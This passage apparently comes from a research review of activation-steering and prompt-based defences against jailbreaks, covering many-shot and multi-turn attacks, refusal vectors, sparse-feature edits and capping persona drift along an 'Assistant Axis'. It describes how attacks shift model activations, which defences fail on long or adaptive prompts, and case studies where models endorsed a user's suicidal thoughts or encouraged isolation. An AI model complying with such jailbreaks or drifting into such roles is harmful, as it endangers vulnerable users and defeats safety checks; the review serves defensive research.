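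As in fine-tuning, narrow examples had broad effects. The result also means that an account based on fine-tuning has to specify which text counts as training data. In ordinary fine-tuning, the developer chooses which answers the model should imitate, but in a prompt, what counts as training data seems to depend on the framing. A vector computed from harmful text in one frame may therefore not capture the same text's effect in another.

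Repairing a fine-tuned model can also leave some of the damage. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined remedies for emergent misalignment, including mixing in benign training data and fine-tuning on benign data afterward. Misalignment could still return when test prompts contained cues from the original training data. If a hostile context acts like fine-tuning, a benign correction added later might suppress the behavior only until a cue brings it back.

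### How a harmful request's activation drifts

Chen and colleagues began with a measurement that doesn't depend on the fine-tuning theory. They placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples before the same harmful request and recorded the activation at the last token. Any change in this activation had to come from the examples, because the request stayed the same.

To display the results, they ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on harmful and benign requests without any examples and found the two directions along which the models' activations varied most. Harmful and benign requests formed separate regions in the plane of these two directions. With one example, the fixed request's activation lay in the harmful region, and the model refused. With 2, 4 and 8 examples, the activation moved steadily toward the benign region, and at 16 it had crossed over completely.

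This is encouraging for activation interventions because it suggests that at least part of the attack acts along a direction that a defender can find in advance from ordinary requests. It also fits Ball and colleagues' finding that most jailbreak vectors point partly away from harmfulness. A defender could, for instance, set a minimum for the activation's component along the harmful direction, which could keep the request's representation from drifting into the benign region.

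However, a plane chosen to separate harmful from benign requests can't show drift in the thousands of other dimensions of a model's activations. Chen and colleagues also report no control with harmless examples of the same length, so the drift might come partly from length, as Kim and colleagues' results would suggest.

The drift also doesn't closely match the attack's success. The activation had already crossed into the benign region at 16 examples, but the attack was most successful at 64 on Llama and kept improving up to 256 on Qwen. Something besides the crossing must contribute to the later rise, perhaps further movement along the same direction or a change the plane doesn't capture.

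An activation edit could test whether the drift causes compliance. A researcher could take a prompt with 16 or more examples and move the activation at the request's last token back to where it was after one example. If refusal returned, the drift would be a cause of compliance. If the model still complied, the examples would have to be acting through another route, such as the cache. Chen and colleagues intervened by adding text and didn't run this test.

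### One refusal at the end of the prompt

The defence, SafeEnd, follows the user's real request with a short exchange in which a user makes a harmful request and the assistant declines. This exchange is the same for every attack and model. Because the exchange is plain text, SafeEnd also works on models that outsiders can reach only through an interface.

Chen and colleagues tested SafeEnd against four attacks: ordinary many-shot jailbreaking, a variant called PANDAS with more carefully chosen examples, and two multi-turn attacks, Crescendo and X-Teaming. The harmful requests came from two similar collections, HarmBench and AdvBench. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SafeEnd reduced the average success rate over the eight combinations of attack and collection from 76.7% to 2.8%. Two defences that retrain the model left it at 33.3% and 30.3%. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, SafeEnd reduced the average from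 45.2% to 1.9%.

On GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the defence reduced the success rate of many-shot attacks from about 10% to between 4% and 5%. Multi-turn attacks were far more effective without the defence, reaching 100% in one case. The defence reduced their success rate to zero for all four models and both sets of requests.

The drawbacks were small. Scores on general and long-context tests fell by less than one percentage point, and the extra text added about 0.05 seconds to a 64-shot query. Wrongful refusals rose only slightly on Llama, from 9.0% to 9.2% on one test and from 8.0% to 8.4% on another. On Qwen, they doubled on one of the tests, but only from 1.6% to 3.2%.

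The paper is inconsistent about shot counts, so the exact size of the defence's effect is uncertain. The main results list the attack's success rate on undefended Qwen as 39.5% with 32 shots, but the discussion of scaling lists it as 22.0%. If the lower figure is right, the main comparison overstates the attack's success on undefended Qwen. There is also a smaller mismatch for the defended Llama model, whose eight individual results average about 2.3% rather than the stated 2.8%. Neither discrepancy is large enough to account for the defence's effect.

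The attack success rate depended heavily on where the refusal appeared in the prompt. The table shows this rate on Llama, in percent, for three positions.

| Position of the refusal | HarmBench, many-shot | HarmBench, Crescendo | AdvBench, many-shot | AdvBench, Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal added | 63.5 | 77.0 | 74.8 | 86.2 |
| Start of the prompt | 58.0 | 71.5 | 69.0 | 80.3 |
| Middle of the attack | 42.5 | 55.8 | 51.2 | 63.0 |
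| End, after the request | 4.2 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 0.0 |

The weak result at the start of the prompt agrees with Anthropic's experiment, in which refusals placed there also helped little. More refusals don't seem to make up for a bad position. Another defence in Chen and colleagues' comparison inserts ten safe examples, but the many-shot attack on Llama still succeeded 55.0% of the time.

### Does the fine-tuning account explain the defence?

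Chen and colleagues argue that each harmful example in the context acts like a training step on that example, and that the refusal acts as a step the other way. Let Z be the request's activation, and let gᵢ be the change in Z that training on example i would cause at a learning rate of one. Leaving out small corrections, their formula for the shift is

ΔZ ≈ (η/N)(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)

The paper claims to prove that reading N examples moves the activation in the direction of fine-tuning on them, but its derivation starts by defining the new activation as the one a fine-tuning step would produce. It correctly calculates the effect of a small training step without showing that the context has the same effect. One could test this by fine-tuning the model on the same harmful examples, measuring the request's activation with no context, and comparing the resulting shift with the one the context causes.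 The paper reports no such comparison.

The factor 1/N causes another problem, since it turns the sum into an average. If every example contributes about the same change g, then

ΔZ ≈ (η/N)(N·g) = η·g

The result is the same for 1 example as for 16, which contradicts the steady drift that the formula is meant to explain. An average could still grow if later examples had larger effects or if η increased with N, but either would be an extra assumption. Elsewhere in the derivation, Chen and colleagues use a plain sum for explicit fine-tuning. A sum predicts growth but is hard to reconcile with the defence.

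With the defence in place, the attack success rate on Llama stayed at or below 4.2% for every number of shots from 32 to 256, and results were similar on Qwen, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Over this range, the refusal worked better than two accounts would predict for a fixed correction. If harmful updates add up, 256 examples should have a much larger effect than 32 and eventually outweigh a single refusal of fixed strength. Bigelow and colleagues' equation likewise implies that a fixed correction only raises the number of examples the attack needs to succeed.

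Chen and colleagues' explanation is that a refusal produces an unusually large training signal because safety training maps many different harmful requests onto one compact response. Ordinary fine-tuning suggests that the signal should be small. Training changes a model most when the model gave the example a low probability, and a safety-trained model already gives refusals a high probability. In the simplest case, with only two possible answers, the push on the log-odds is proportional to one minus the probability the model gave the example's answer. If the model refuses 99% of the time, a refusal pushes with a strength of 0.01 and a harmful answer with 0.99, which is 99 times as strong.

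This changes if the updates happen one after another. Suppose many harmful examples have already reduced the chance of refusal to 10%. A refusal at that point would produce an update with a strength of 0.9, so it would have more effect at the end of the attack than at the start. A sequential version of the account could therefore explain part of the effect of position. Chen and colleagues' formula can't, because it calculates every update from the original weights and adds them up, so their order makes no difference.

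The most serious difficulty is that Llama and Qwen are causal models, in which each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. The refusal comes after the request, so it cannot change the request's activations at any layer. Chen and colleagues' equation for the defence gives the request's activation as the harmful shift plus a safe shift caused by the refusal, but that safe shift is zero in these models.

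The refusal must therefore act on the tokens that come after it, including the answer. When the model starts to answer, its context contains the harmful examples, the request and the refusal, and the refusal is the most recent demonstration of how to treat a harmful request. If the model follows the latest example, that would explain both the effect of position and the lack of decline at 256 shots. The small effect on harmless tasks suggests that the model still responds to the user's request rather than repeating the refusal. But this explanation is also untested.

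Placing the refusal between the last harmful example and the real request would help to distinguish the two explanations. The refusal would still be the latest training step, and the request's tokens could attend to it, so the fine-tuning account predicts that it should work about as well there as at the end. If it worked much less well, the important factor would be having the refusal immediately before the answer. Chen and colleagues tested three positions but not this one, and their end position changes both how recent the refusal is and whether it comes before or after the request.

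The defence's appended text does not change the request's activations, so when the defence succeeded, the model refused even though those activations had presumably drifted toward the benign region. Drift at the request is therefore not enough to make the model comply. This suggests that, for an activation edit, the state from which the answer begins may matter more than the state of the request, and that an edit during the answer could work even if it leaves the cached prompt unchanged.

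An activation edit justifies its extra complexity only if it works where SafeEnd's added text fails. Two plausible cases are very long prompts and attackers who expect the refusal and write the prompt so that the model disregards it. The inputs in the evaluated attacks averaged only about 1,600 to 5,300 tokens, depending on the model, whereas Anthropic's attacks ran to nearly 70,000. X-Teaming and Crescendo respond to the model's answers, but neither was designed to defeat SafeEnd. Chen and colleagues tested no attack that was, and they list more adaptive adversaries as future work. They have also published the short passage their defence depends on, so an attacker can test prompts against the exact text.

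## Refusal steering and concept suppression on jailbreak tests

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) directly compared an activation edit with added instructions during a many-shot attack of up to 200 examples. Subtracting a trained vector from the model's activations worked much better than putting instructions in a system prompt at the start of the context, and about as well as putting similar instructions after the user's request. However, the examples taught harmless formatting habits, such as adding hashtags. The other defences in this section push the model toward refusing harmful requests, but researchers have tested them almost entirely on short prompts.

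### Training a vector to suppress a concept

Instead of subtracting average activations, Wu and colleagues train their vectors with a method they call RePS (Reference-free Preference Steering). For each concept they use 72 instructions, each with an ordinary answer y and an answer y′ that contains the concept. The model's weights stay fixed while training adjusts the vector w. With the vector added, the model should prefer y′. With the activation's component along w removed, it should prefer y. The two preferences are

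Δ₊ = β₊·log p(y′)/|y′| − log p(y)/|y| (vector added)

Δ₋ = β₋·log p(y)/|y| − log p(y′)/|y′| (component removed)

where |y| is the number of tokens in y. Training minimizes −log σ(Δ₊) − log σ(Δ₋), where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the steering equation. The weights β are at least 1 and grow when the unedited model finds the preferred answer unlikely.

The removal step subtracts the component along w only when it is positive, which caps that component at zero. In the suppression tests, however, Wu and colleagues subtracted a fixed multiple of w. They chose the range of strengths so that the added vector would be roughly as long as the model's activations, which makes this a large edit.

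The suppression score ranges from 0 to 2 and combines the absence of the concept, fluency, and how well the answer followed the rest of the instruction. When users simply asked for one of 100 ordinary concepts, a system prompt forbidding the concept scored higher than the vector on Gemma-3-12B, at 1.30 against 1.04.

The vector did better on 20 formatting rules, such as replying only in Spanish or using only capital letters. The table gives scores for plain requests and for requests that also told the model to ignore its other instructions.

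| Defence | 12B, plain | 12B, override | 27B, plain | 27B, override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt before the request | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| System prompt after the request | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| Subtracted vector | 1.10 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.73 |

The override cost the vector less than a quarter of its score, and the system prompts between 44% and 83% of theirs.

For the many-shot test, Wu and colleagues used Gemma-3-12B and edited activations only in the answer and the last 100 tokens of the prompt. This left almost all of the cached examples unedited, but the vector still worked as well as the system prompt placed at the end. The result supports the idea that an edit near the answer can work without correcting the whole context.

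Wu and colleagues' NeurIPS slides state that suppression by intervention outperforms system prompts as the context grows, but in the paper this holds only for system prompts at the start. The slides also state that more shots do not degrade instruction following or fluency, which is a narrower claim than that suppression itself stays constant. One clear advantage of the vector over the prompt at the end is that it has no text to leak. In one 200-shot example, Gemma-3-27B restated the hidden instructions in its answer.

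The comparison also favors the vector in one respect. The sample attack directly targets system prompts by telling the model to ignore both earlier and later instructions, but it does not target the vector.

### Does this contradict the crossover argument?

Under Bigelow and colleagues' equation, a strong fixed edit can hold for many shots before it fails. In the earlier worked example, the strongest edit lasted until 256 shots. Wu and colleagues tested more shots than Bigelow's 128, but we can't infer from good results at 200 what would happen at 2,000.

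The experiments also differ in ways that could shift the crossover. Bigelow and colleagues took their vectors from differences in one-word answers, while RePS trains on whole answers and uses large edits. Their personality questions had only two possible answers, whereas a model told to stop using hashtags can still give a good answer in many other ways.

The vectors worked well against emojis, exclamation marks and replies in another language, but less well against the past tense, the passive voice and double line breaks. Wu and colleagues suggest that the first three are easier to suppress because they are further from the model's usual output. Harmful answers may also be harder to suppress, because they can look much like ordinary helpful answers except for their subject.

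Their printed sample also shows that suppression can be shallow. When a user asked for gift-wrapping instructions in capital letters, the edited model wrote that it was using all capitals but used ordinary mixed case. Changing only the format is enough for a formatting rule, but a defence against harmful requests has to change the substance of the answer.

### The cost of a constant push toward refusal

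It is easy to make a refusal vector strong enough to stop short jailbreaks. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured how much this harms responses to harmless requests by adding the same refusal vector to every request on three models. The table compares this with their own method, described below. XSTest consists of harmless questions that sound dangerous, and all figures are percentages.

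| Model and measure | No edit | Constant push | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, attacks stopped | 48 | 100 | 92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest questions answered | 92 | 4 | 91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K accuracy | 81 | 65 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, attacks stopped | 21 | 100 | 97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, XSTest questions answered | 97 | 72 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K accuracy | 96 | 1 | 95 |
| Gemma-2-9B, attacks stopped | 25 | 99 | 98 |
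| Gemma-2-9B, XSTest questions answered | 82 | 6 | 79 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K accuracy | 79 | 0 | 79 |

With the constant push, Llama answered only 4% of the XSTest questions, and Qwen and Gemma could no longer do school mathematics. These failures do not appear in the first row for each model, where the defence looks almost perfect.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) found that stronger steering increases refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. The gap between the two refusal rates is largest at intermediate strengths and closes at high ones. This is a problem for long contexts, because a defender who strengthens the steering to counter more adversarial examples also makes it less selective.

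One response is to steer only when a request looks harmful. Conditional activation steering, an existing method, does this, but Sheng and colleagues found that it scored zero on both of their mathematics tests for all three models. They attribute this to its hand-set conditions, which classified the problems as malicious.

### Setting the strength for each request

AdaSteer, the method from Zhao and colleagues, measures where a request's activation lies and sets the strength accordingly. It uses a rejection direction and a harmfulness direction, each with its own steering vector:

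h′ = h + λᵣvᵣ + λ_c·v_c

The vector vᵣ pushes toward refusal and v_c toward compliance. Each strength λ is a linear function of the activation's position along the corresponding direction, and requests further from refusal get a stronger push. Zhao and colleagues fitted these functions by measuring how strong a push each request in a set needed before the model changed its answer, then tuned them on a small set of jailbreaks separate from the test data.

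The rejection direction alone can't separate attacks from honest requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary instructions lay further from refusal, on average, than one type of machine-optimized jailbreak, and they received a slightly stronger push toward refusal (0.09 against 0.08). The harmfulness direction did separate them, giving harmless requests a push toward compliance of 0.22 to 0.32, while no type of jailbreak averaged more than 0.10. Removing the compliance vector left the defence almost as effective, but Llama then answered only 74% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, down from 98%.

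With both vectors, AdaSteer stopped about 92% of attacks on Llama and Qwen and 86% on Gemma. Without AdaSteer, Qwen stopped 41% and Gemma 30%. The paper reports an average of 38% for unedited Llama, but the seven results behind that figure average 45%. The quality of answers to ordinary instructions stayed close to that of the unedited models.

### An edit that vanishes on harmless requests

AlphaSteer replaces the fixed vector with a matrix Δ, so the edit depends on the whole activation:

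h′ = h + λΔh

Sheng and colleagues want Δh to be zero for harmless requests and equal to the refusal vector r for harmful ones. They first collect activations from many harmless prompts and find the directions in which their components are close to zero. A projection P keeps only the part of an activation that lies in those directions. They then fit a second matrix, Δ̃, so that Δ̃Ph is as close as possible to r for known harmful prompts, and apply the matrix Δ = Δ̃P.

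Suppose harmless activations in two dimensions all have a second coordinate of zero, and a typical harmful request is at (2, 1). P sets the first coordinate to zero, so every harmless activation becomes (0, 0) and the harmful one becomes (0, 1). If Δ̃ maps (0, 1) to r, steering adds λr to the harmful activation and nothing to the harmless ones, however large λ is. Real activations don't fit this pattern exactly, so Sheng and colleagues treat the directions with the smallest values as if they were zero.

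In the table above, AlphaSteer kept most of the protection of the constant push with almost none of its side effects. But this selectivity depends on distinguishing harmful requests from benign ones by their activations, which a long hostile context may prevent. Chen and colleagues found that 16 harmful examples moved a request's activation into the region typical of benign requests. In the two-dimensional example, if such a context moved the harmful request from (2, 1) to (4, 0.1), the request would get only a tenth of the intended push.

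AdaSteer could have a similar problem. If many-shot examples move the activation further from refusal, the method strengthens its push toward refusal, which a fixed vector can't do. But if the examples also make the request look harmless, it strengthens the push toward compliance. Neither paper tested this. A constant push doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't depend on detecting harm. That dependence makes these defences practical for short prompts but may make them less reliable in long ones.

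### Steering with sparse features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. These features often correspond to narrower concepts than the activation's own coordinates do, so editing some of them may cause fewer side effects.

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, use sparse autoencoder features in a defence called CC-Delta. They compare the features on the words of a harmful request when it appears alone and when it appears inside a jailbreak. The words are identical, so any difference must come from the surrounding text. A statistical test picks out features that shift consistently across many requests, and the defence moves the highest-ranked ones back by their average shift. This is similar to subtracting a jailbreak vector, except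 that it leaves most features unchanged. Effective protection often required editing tens to hundreds of features.

CC-Delta was tested on four models: two sizes of Gemma 2, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Its features were selected using five types of jailbreak, and it was then tested on these, seven other types and an adaptive attack. It balanced safety and usefulness better than ordinary steering on all four models, including on jailbreak types not used to select the features. On Llama, removing either the word-by-word comparison or the statistical selection made the balance worse, and removing both left the model safe but of little use.

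Knowledge scores changed little, but models followed instructions less well as protection increased. This decline matters for long contexts, where a user may depend on the model to follow a detailed manual or a long list of requirements.

Once CC-Delta's features and strength are fixed, its edit reduces to adding the same precomputed vector to every activation, so the crossover argument applies to it as much as to any other fixed edit. Its feature-selection method would suit a many-shot test, though, because it requires the harmful request to appear word for word in the attack, and a many-shot prompt ends with that request.

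### Which attacks the tests covered

Later work has not filled the gap. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) compared several steering defences, including AlphaSteer, but only against short attacks. *ALTSTEER* (2026) included a small test of accumulated context. Its defence uses a gate, which checks the activation to decide whether to steer. The gate opened on 93.0% of harmful requests, but on only 89.5% when a harmless question on a related topic and the model's reply came first. The drop is small, but it came from a single friendly exchange, which is a very mild test.

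| Source | Attacks | Many-shot | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Orders to ignore instructions; up to 200 examples | Yes, for harmless formatting rules | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | Role-play (AIM); optimized prompts (AutoDAN, GCG); disguised or encoded requests (Jailbroken, Cipher, ReNeLLM); other languages (MultiLingual) | No | No |
| Sheng and colleagues | The same list, with automatic rewriting (PAIR) in place of other languages | No | No |
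| Assogba and colleagues | Four role-play templates; an encyclopedia framing; a few examples in JSON, a structured data format; a request split into parts; five kinds of persuasion; PAIR | A few examples only | No |
| *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* | GCG; AutoDAN; nested fiction; a pre-written start to the answer; requests stripped of warning signs | No | No |
| *ALTSTEER* | Harmful requests after one harmless exchange | No | One earlier exchange, gate only |

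PAIR repeatedly rewrites its prompt based on the model's answers, but each attempt starts a new conversation, so it doesn't test long ones. None of these papers reports a refusal defence against hundreds of harmful examples.

Success rates from different papers are also hard to compare, even when the attacks have the same names. Unedited Qwen2.5-7B stopped the AIM role-play attack 92% of the time in Zhao and colleagues' tests but only 25% of the time in Sheng and colleagues'. Surgical, an older steering defence, had an average success rate on Qwen of 40% in the first paper and 80% in the second. The two papers' lists of attacks differ by only one item, so the exact prompts and settings must matter a lot. This makes it risky to extrapolate from short attacks to a 256-shot prompt.

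### When harmless steering weakens refusal

Steering can also make a model easier to jailbreak without the developer intending it. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) used only harmless data to build one vector for reducing refusals of harmless requests and another for making models answer in JSON.

The compliance vector reduced Llama-3-8B's refusals of harmless requests from 2% to zero, but it also raised the success rate of harmful requests made without a jailbreak from 2% to 38.5%. The JSON vector raised this rate from zero to 11.5% on Llama-2-7B. An automated jailbreak alone succeeded 77% of the time against Llama-2-7B. Adding the compliance vector raised that rate to 95%, and adding the JSON vector instead raised it to about 89%.

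Xiong and colleagues compared the steered and unsteered models' predictions token by token and found the largest differences in the first few tokens, where a model usually begins either to refuse or to comply. Once a model starts to comply, it tends to continue. Steering also moved the activations of harmful requests toward those of harmless ones. About 60% crossed to the harmless side in a two-dimensional plot, but the exact share means little because the plotting method distorts distances. Building the steering vector from a mixture of harmless and harmful prompts reduced the problem in preliminary tests.

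In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of vectors, for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness, on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the vector and model, steering raised the attack success rate by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50. The largest changes came when they combined steering with simple jailbreak templates. Without a template, the change was usually less than 15 points.

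The proposed explanation is that a vector pointing partly away from the refusal direction weakens refusal, whatever the vector is meant to do. Overlap with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in the vectors' effects on five of the six models, under one of the two templates. It explained almost none of the variation on the smallest model, Qwen 3B. A trait's name poorly predicted its vector's effect on attacks. Steering toward sycophancy made attacks easier, as one might expect, but steering toward opposition to LGBTQ rights made them harder and also made the model refuse harmless requests more often.

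Li and colleagues then removed the overlapping part from each vector before adding it. On the five larger models, this reduced the effect on attacks by only about 15–25% on average, though the effect should have almost disappeared if overlap were its only cause. They suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, or that later layers rebuild the removed component. Overlap is therefore useful for predicting whether a vector will affect attacks, but removing it reduces that effect only modestly.

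The same weakness limits a defence that restores only the refusal direction. Harmless steering could also reduce the number of examples a many-shot attacker needs. In the worked example from Bigelow and colleagues' equation, an edit that raises the log-odds of the unwanted behavior by 1 lowers the crossover from 16 examples to 9. Neither Xiong's nor Li's group tested many-shot attacks, so the size of this effect in a real model is unknown. A developer who steers for format or tone would have to measure it with the steering on.

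## Persona drift and activation capping

Steering toward refusal helps only when a model faces a request it should refuse, and some of the worst long conversations contain no such request. For example, when a lonely user confides in a chatbot, it may gradually take on the role of a devoted companion and encourage the user to withdraw from other people. Lu and colleagues treat this as drift from the model's default assistant persona. They found a direction in activation space that measures how close a model is to that persona, and they capped activations along it to keep the model from drifting too far.

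### Building the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues studied three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They drew up 275 roles, including editor, jester, ghost and oracle, and five instructions for playing each one. Each model answered 240 questions under each instruction, giving 1,200 answers per role. A judge model rated how fully the model played the role in each answer, and the researchers dropped answers in which it kept its usual persona or refused. They then averaged the residual stream over each role's remaining answers to get a vector for that role.

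They also recorded the model answering as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference

v = (mean activation as the default assistant) − (mean of the vectors for fully played roles)

computed separately at every layer. A high component along v means that the model is close to its default persona.

The idea for this axis came from how the role vectors differ. In all three models, the vectors varied most along a direction from figures such as bards and ghosts to reviewers and consultants, with the default assistant almost at the consultants' end. Gemma showed nearly the same pattern before post-training. So post-training seems to place a model at one end of a range of characters it had already learned from human text.

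The axis measures distance from the assistant persona, not harmfulness. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers after playing the demon. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers, so the axis is useful for defence. But keeping a model there also restricts harmless characters.

### Where models drift

Lu and colleagues tested when models leave their default persona by having other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects and repeated the experiment with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as the user.

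The models mostly stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding or writing, although Gemma drifted somewhat in writing. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, all three moved much further away, whichever model played the user. None of these simulated users was trying to jailbreak the models.

The model reached its lowest positions on the axis after users pressed it to reflect on its own processes or describe what it experiences, revealed emotional distress, or asked for writing in a particular voice. Technical questions, editing and well-defined tasks kept it in its usual persona. A cap on this axis would therefore also affect its responses to some legitimate requests, such as a novelist's request for a rougher, more ironic narrator.

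### Does drift accumulate?

Many-shot jailbreaking gets stronger as the attacker adds examples, so a fixed activation edit eventually fails. Persona drift would pose the same problem if every emotional or philosophical message moved the model a little further from its starting point.

Lu and colleagues tested how well a user's message predicts the model's position on the axis in its next answer. They converted 15,000 messages into vectors that represent their meaning and fitted a regression to them. The latest message alone explained 53–77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the position had changed since the previous answer.

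The message predicted the model's position better than it predicted the change in position. This is evidence against the simplest kind of accumulation, in which each message shifts the model from its current position. In that case, the message should predict the change better.

The low figure for the change is also about what we would expect if nothing accumulated. Suppose that each position depends only on the latest message and random noise, and that the message explains 65% of the variation in position. The change also depends on the previous position, which the latest message doesn't determine. The latest message would therefore explain about a third of the variation in the change if consecutive messages were unrelated, and about 12% if their effects had a correlation of 0.5, which is plausible for messages in the same conversation.

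The regression doesn't show that the earlier conversation is irrelevant, because, as Lu and colleagues note, a user's message depends on what came before. A user who has been told for ten turns that they have awakened the model will write a different message from a user who has just started talking to it. The conversation can therefore escalate even if the model responds only to the latest message.

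A cleaner test is to ask the same question after different contexts. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this with real sessions between people and AI coding agents. They copied a session at a chosen point, asked the copy a personal question, such as what its favorite programming language was, and then discarded the copy so the question couldn't affect the session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length and turn structure. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (the model spoke as if it had personal tastes) to 3 (it answered fully as an assistant).

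After one long real session of 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than they did after the filler. Both versions ended with the same question, so the context matters beyond the latest message. Coding can look safe in Lu's experiment and not in this one because Lu's group measured the model while it answered coding questions, whereas Ding's group interrupted the coding to ask something personal.

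But when Ding and colleagues repeated the measurement on 57 sessions, the drift was already present at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly. In a closer look at four Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 had drifted after a single agent step and Sonnet 4.6 by step 25, while Opus 4.1 never did. Most of these tests gave the model only a fixed window of about 30,000 characters, which would by itself limit any growth in drift. Giving the model the full history changed the drift by only 0.01 points on average, though the uncertainty ran from −0.17 to 0.18. Summarizing the older part of a session, as coding agents do when they run out of context space, didn't reliably reset the drift.

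The size of the effect is less certain than its timing. For Claude Sonnet 5, the main model in the 57-session study, the average drift was 0.165 points according to the main judge, but estimates from five judges ranged from −0.116 to 0.166. The judges agreed more on which models drifted most. In tests on newer models in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 by almost nothing.

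Drift seems to grow gradually when two models talk to each other. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates and found that conversations between copies of the same model started out alike but moved toward endpoints typical of that model. They measured the text rather than activations, so the models' positions on the Assistant Axis are unknown. A model that responded only to the latest message could still produce this pattern, because each answer becomes the other copy's next message.

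Drift that depends mainly on the current message is easier to counter than many-shot jailbreaking, because an edit strong enough at turn 5 may still be strong enough at turn 50. The evidence for this kind of drift comes from ordinary conversations and coding sessions, not from attackers trying to make drift accumulate.

### Setting the floor

Lu and colleagues apply a cap with a floor τ along the Assistant Axis, as in the toy example. If τ is 5, the cap leaves a component of 7 unchanged, adds 3 to a component of 2, and adds 6 to a component of −1.

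To choose τ, the researchers looked at where 912,000 recorded answers fell on the axis and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. They report that it lies close to the average for the model's ordinary assistant answers, so the limit is less lenient than it sounds. Most of the recorded answers came from models playing a role or showing an assigned trait, so the percentiles presumably count from the assistant end.

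The cap therefore affects normal answers too, not only those where the model has gone badly wrong. With a floor near the assistant's average, roughly half of its normal answers would fall slightly below the floor and get a small push. The benchmark results have to show that these pushes are harmless.

Capping one layer was not enough. The best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. The capping results don't include Gemma. Lu and colleagues applied the cap at every token, including those in the user's messages, so the conversation cached in the later layers also reflects the correction.

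### Results on persona jailbreaks

Lu and colleagues measured the success rates on short prompts, using 1,100 combinations from an existing collection of persona jailbreaks. Each consists of an instruction assigning the model a character likely to comply, followed by a harmful question. Without any defence, these succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, while the same questions without the persona got harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time.

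Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% with no measured loss on benchmarks of instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU Pro), school mathematics (GSM8K) and emotional intelligence (EQ-Bench). Some settings slightly improved a few scores. Capping did much less damage than the constant push toward refusal, which left Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B almost unable to do school mathematics.

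Capping is also only a partial defense. The 60% is a relative reduction, so if the undefended rates were in the range above, roughly 26% to 35% of the jailbreaks would still succeed. This is far above the rate without a persona, so capping does not restore the original behavior. A higher floor or more capped layers might stop more jailbreaks, but Lu's group chose these settings because stronger protection began to reduce capability.

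The researchers also appear to have chosen the floor and the layers using the same prompts that produced the 60% figure. Reporting the best of many settings tends to overstate the effect, and testing the same settings on new persona jailbreaks would show by how much.

None of the four benchmarks tests writing fiction or keeping up a character, where the cap is most likely to do damage, even though requests for a particular voice were among the causes of drift. One test conversation is encouraging, because capped Qwen still played its assigned role as a dealer in inside information but steered the user toward legal alternatives or refused. Fixed steering toward the assistant had a similar effect, and the model usually gave a harmless answer to a harmful question instead of refusing it.

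### Replayed conversations

The evidence on long conversations consists of four case studies. In each one, a person or another model played the user while the target model responded without a cap. Lu and colleagues then sent the same user messages to the capped model and compared the two models' answers.

In one conversation with Llama, a user in distress grew attached to the model. Llama was cautious at first but later claimed a special bond, and its position on the axis slowly fell. The user stopped wanting to talk to anyone else and eventually expressed suicidal thoughts. Llama failed to recognize the emergency and endorsed those thoughts. The capped model was still warm, but it suggested talking to other people and recognized the later messages as signs of serious distress. Lu and colleagues don't claim that these answers were the best possible response to a person at risk.

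Qwen failed in a similar way with a user who was becoming isolated. In another conversation, it told a user that they were pioneering a new kind of mind, even after the user said their family was worried. With its activations capped, Qwen discussed AI consciousness with more reserve and did not encourage the belief.

The remaining case study began with a persona jailbreak that cast Qwen in the inside-information role. Without a cap, Qwen started far from the assistant end and answered one harmful question after another. When the user switched to ordinary requests for explanations, Qwen gradually returned to its normal range, and it refused the next harmful question in half of the runs. The harmless messages had partly undone the jailbreak, which again suggests that drift is reversible and doesn't simply build up.

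These replays show that capping can change the course of a conversation that went wrong, but they can't be used to estimate its success rate. The researchers chose the conversations because the uncapped model had behaved badly in them, so the capped model only had to do better than a known failure. They did not report how often capping makes a good conversation worse.

Keeping the user's messages fixed could also bias the result in either direction. A real user who got a sensible answer at turn 3 might never have written the desperate message at turn 12, in which case the replay makes the capped model's task too hard. But a user who wanted a companion might have pushed back when the model didn't act like one, and an attacker would have. In those cases the replay makes the task too easy, because it leaves out the pushback. Lu and colleagues report that the mismatch between messages and answers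 didn't badly disrupt the conversations.

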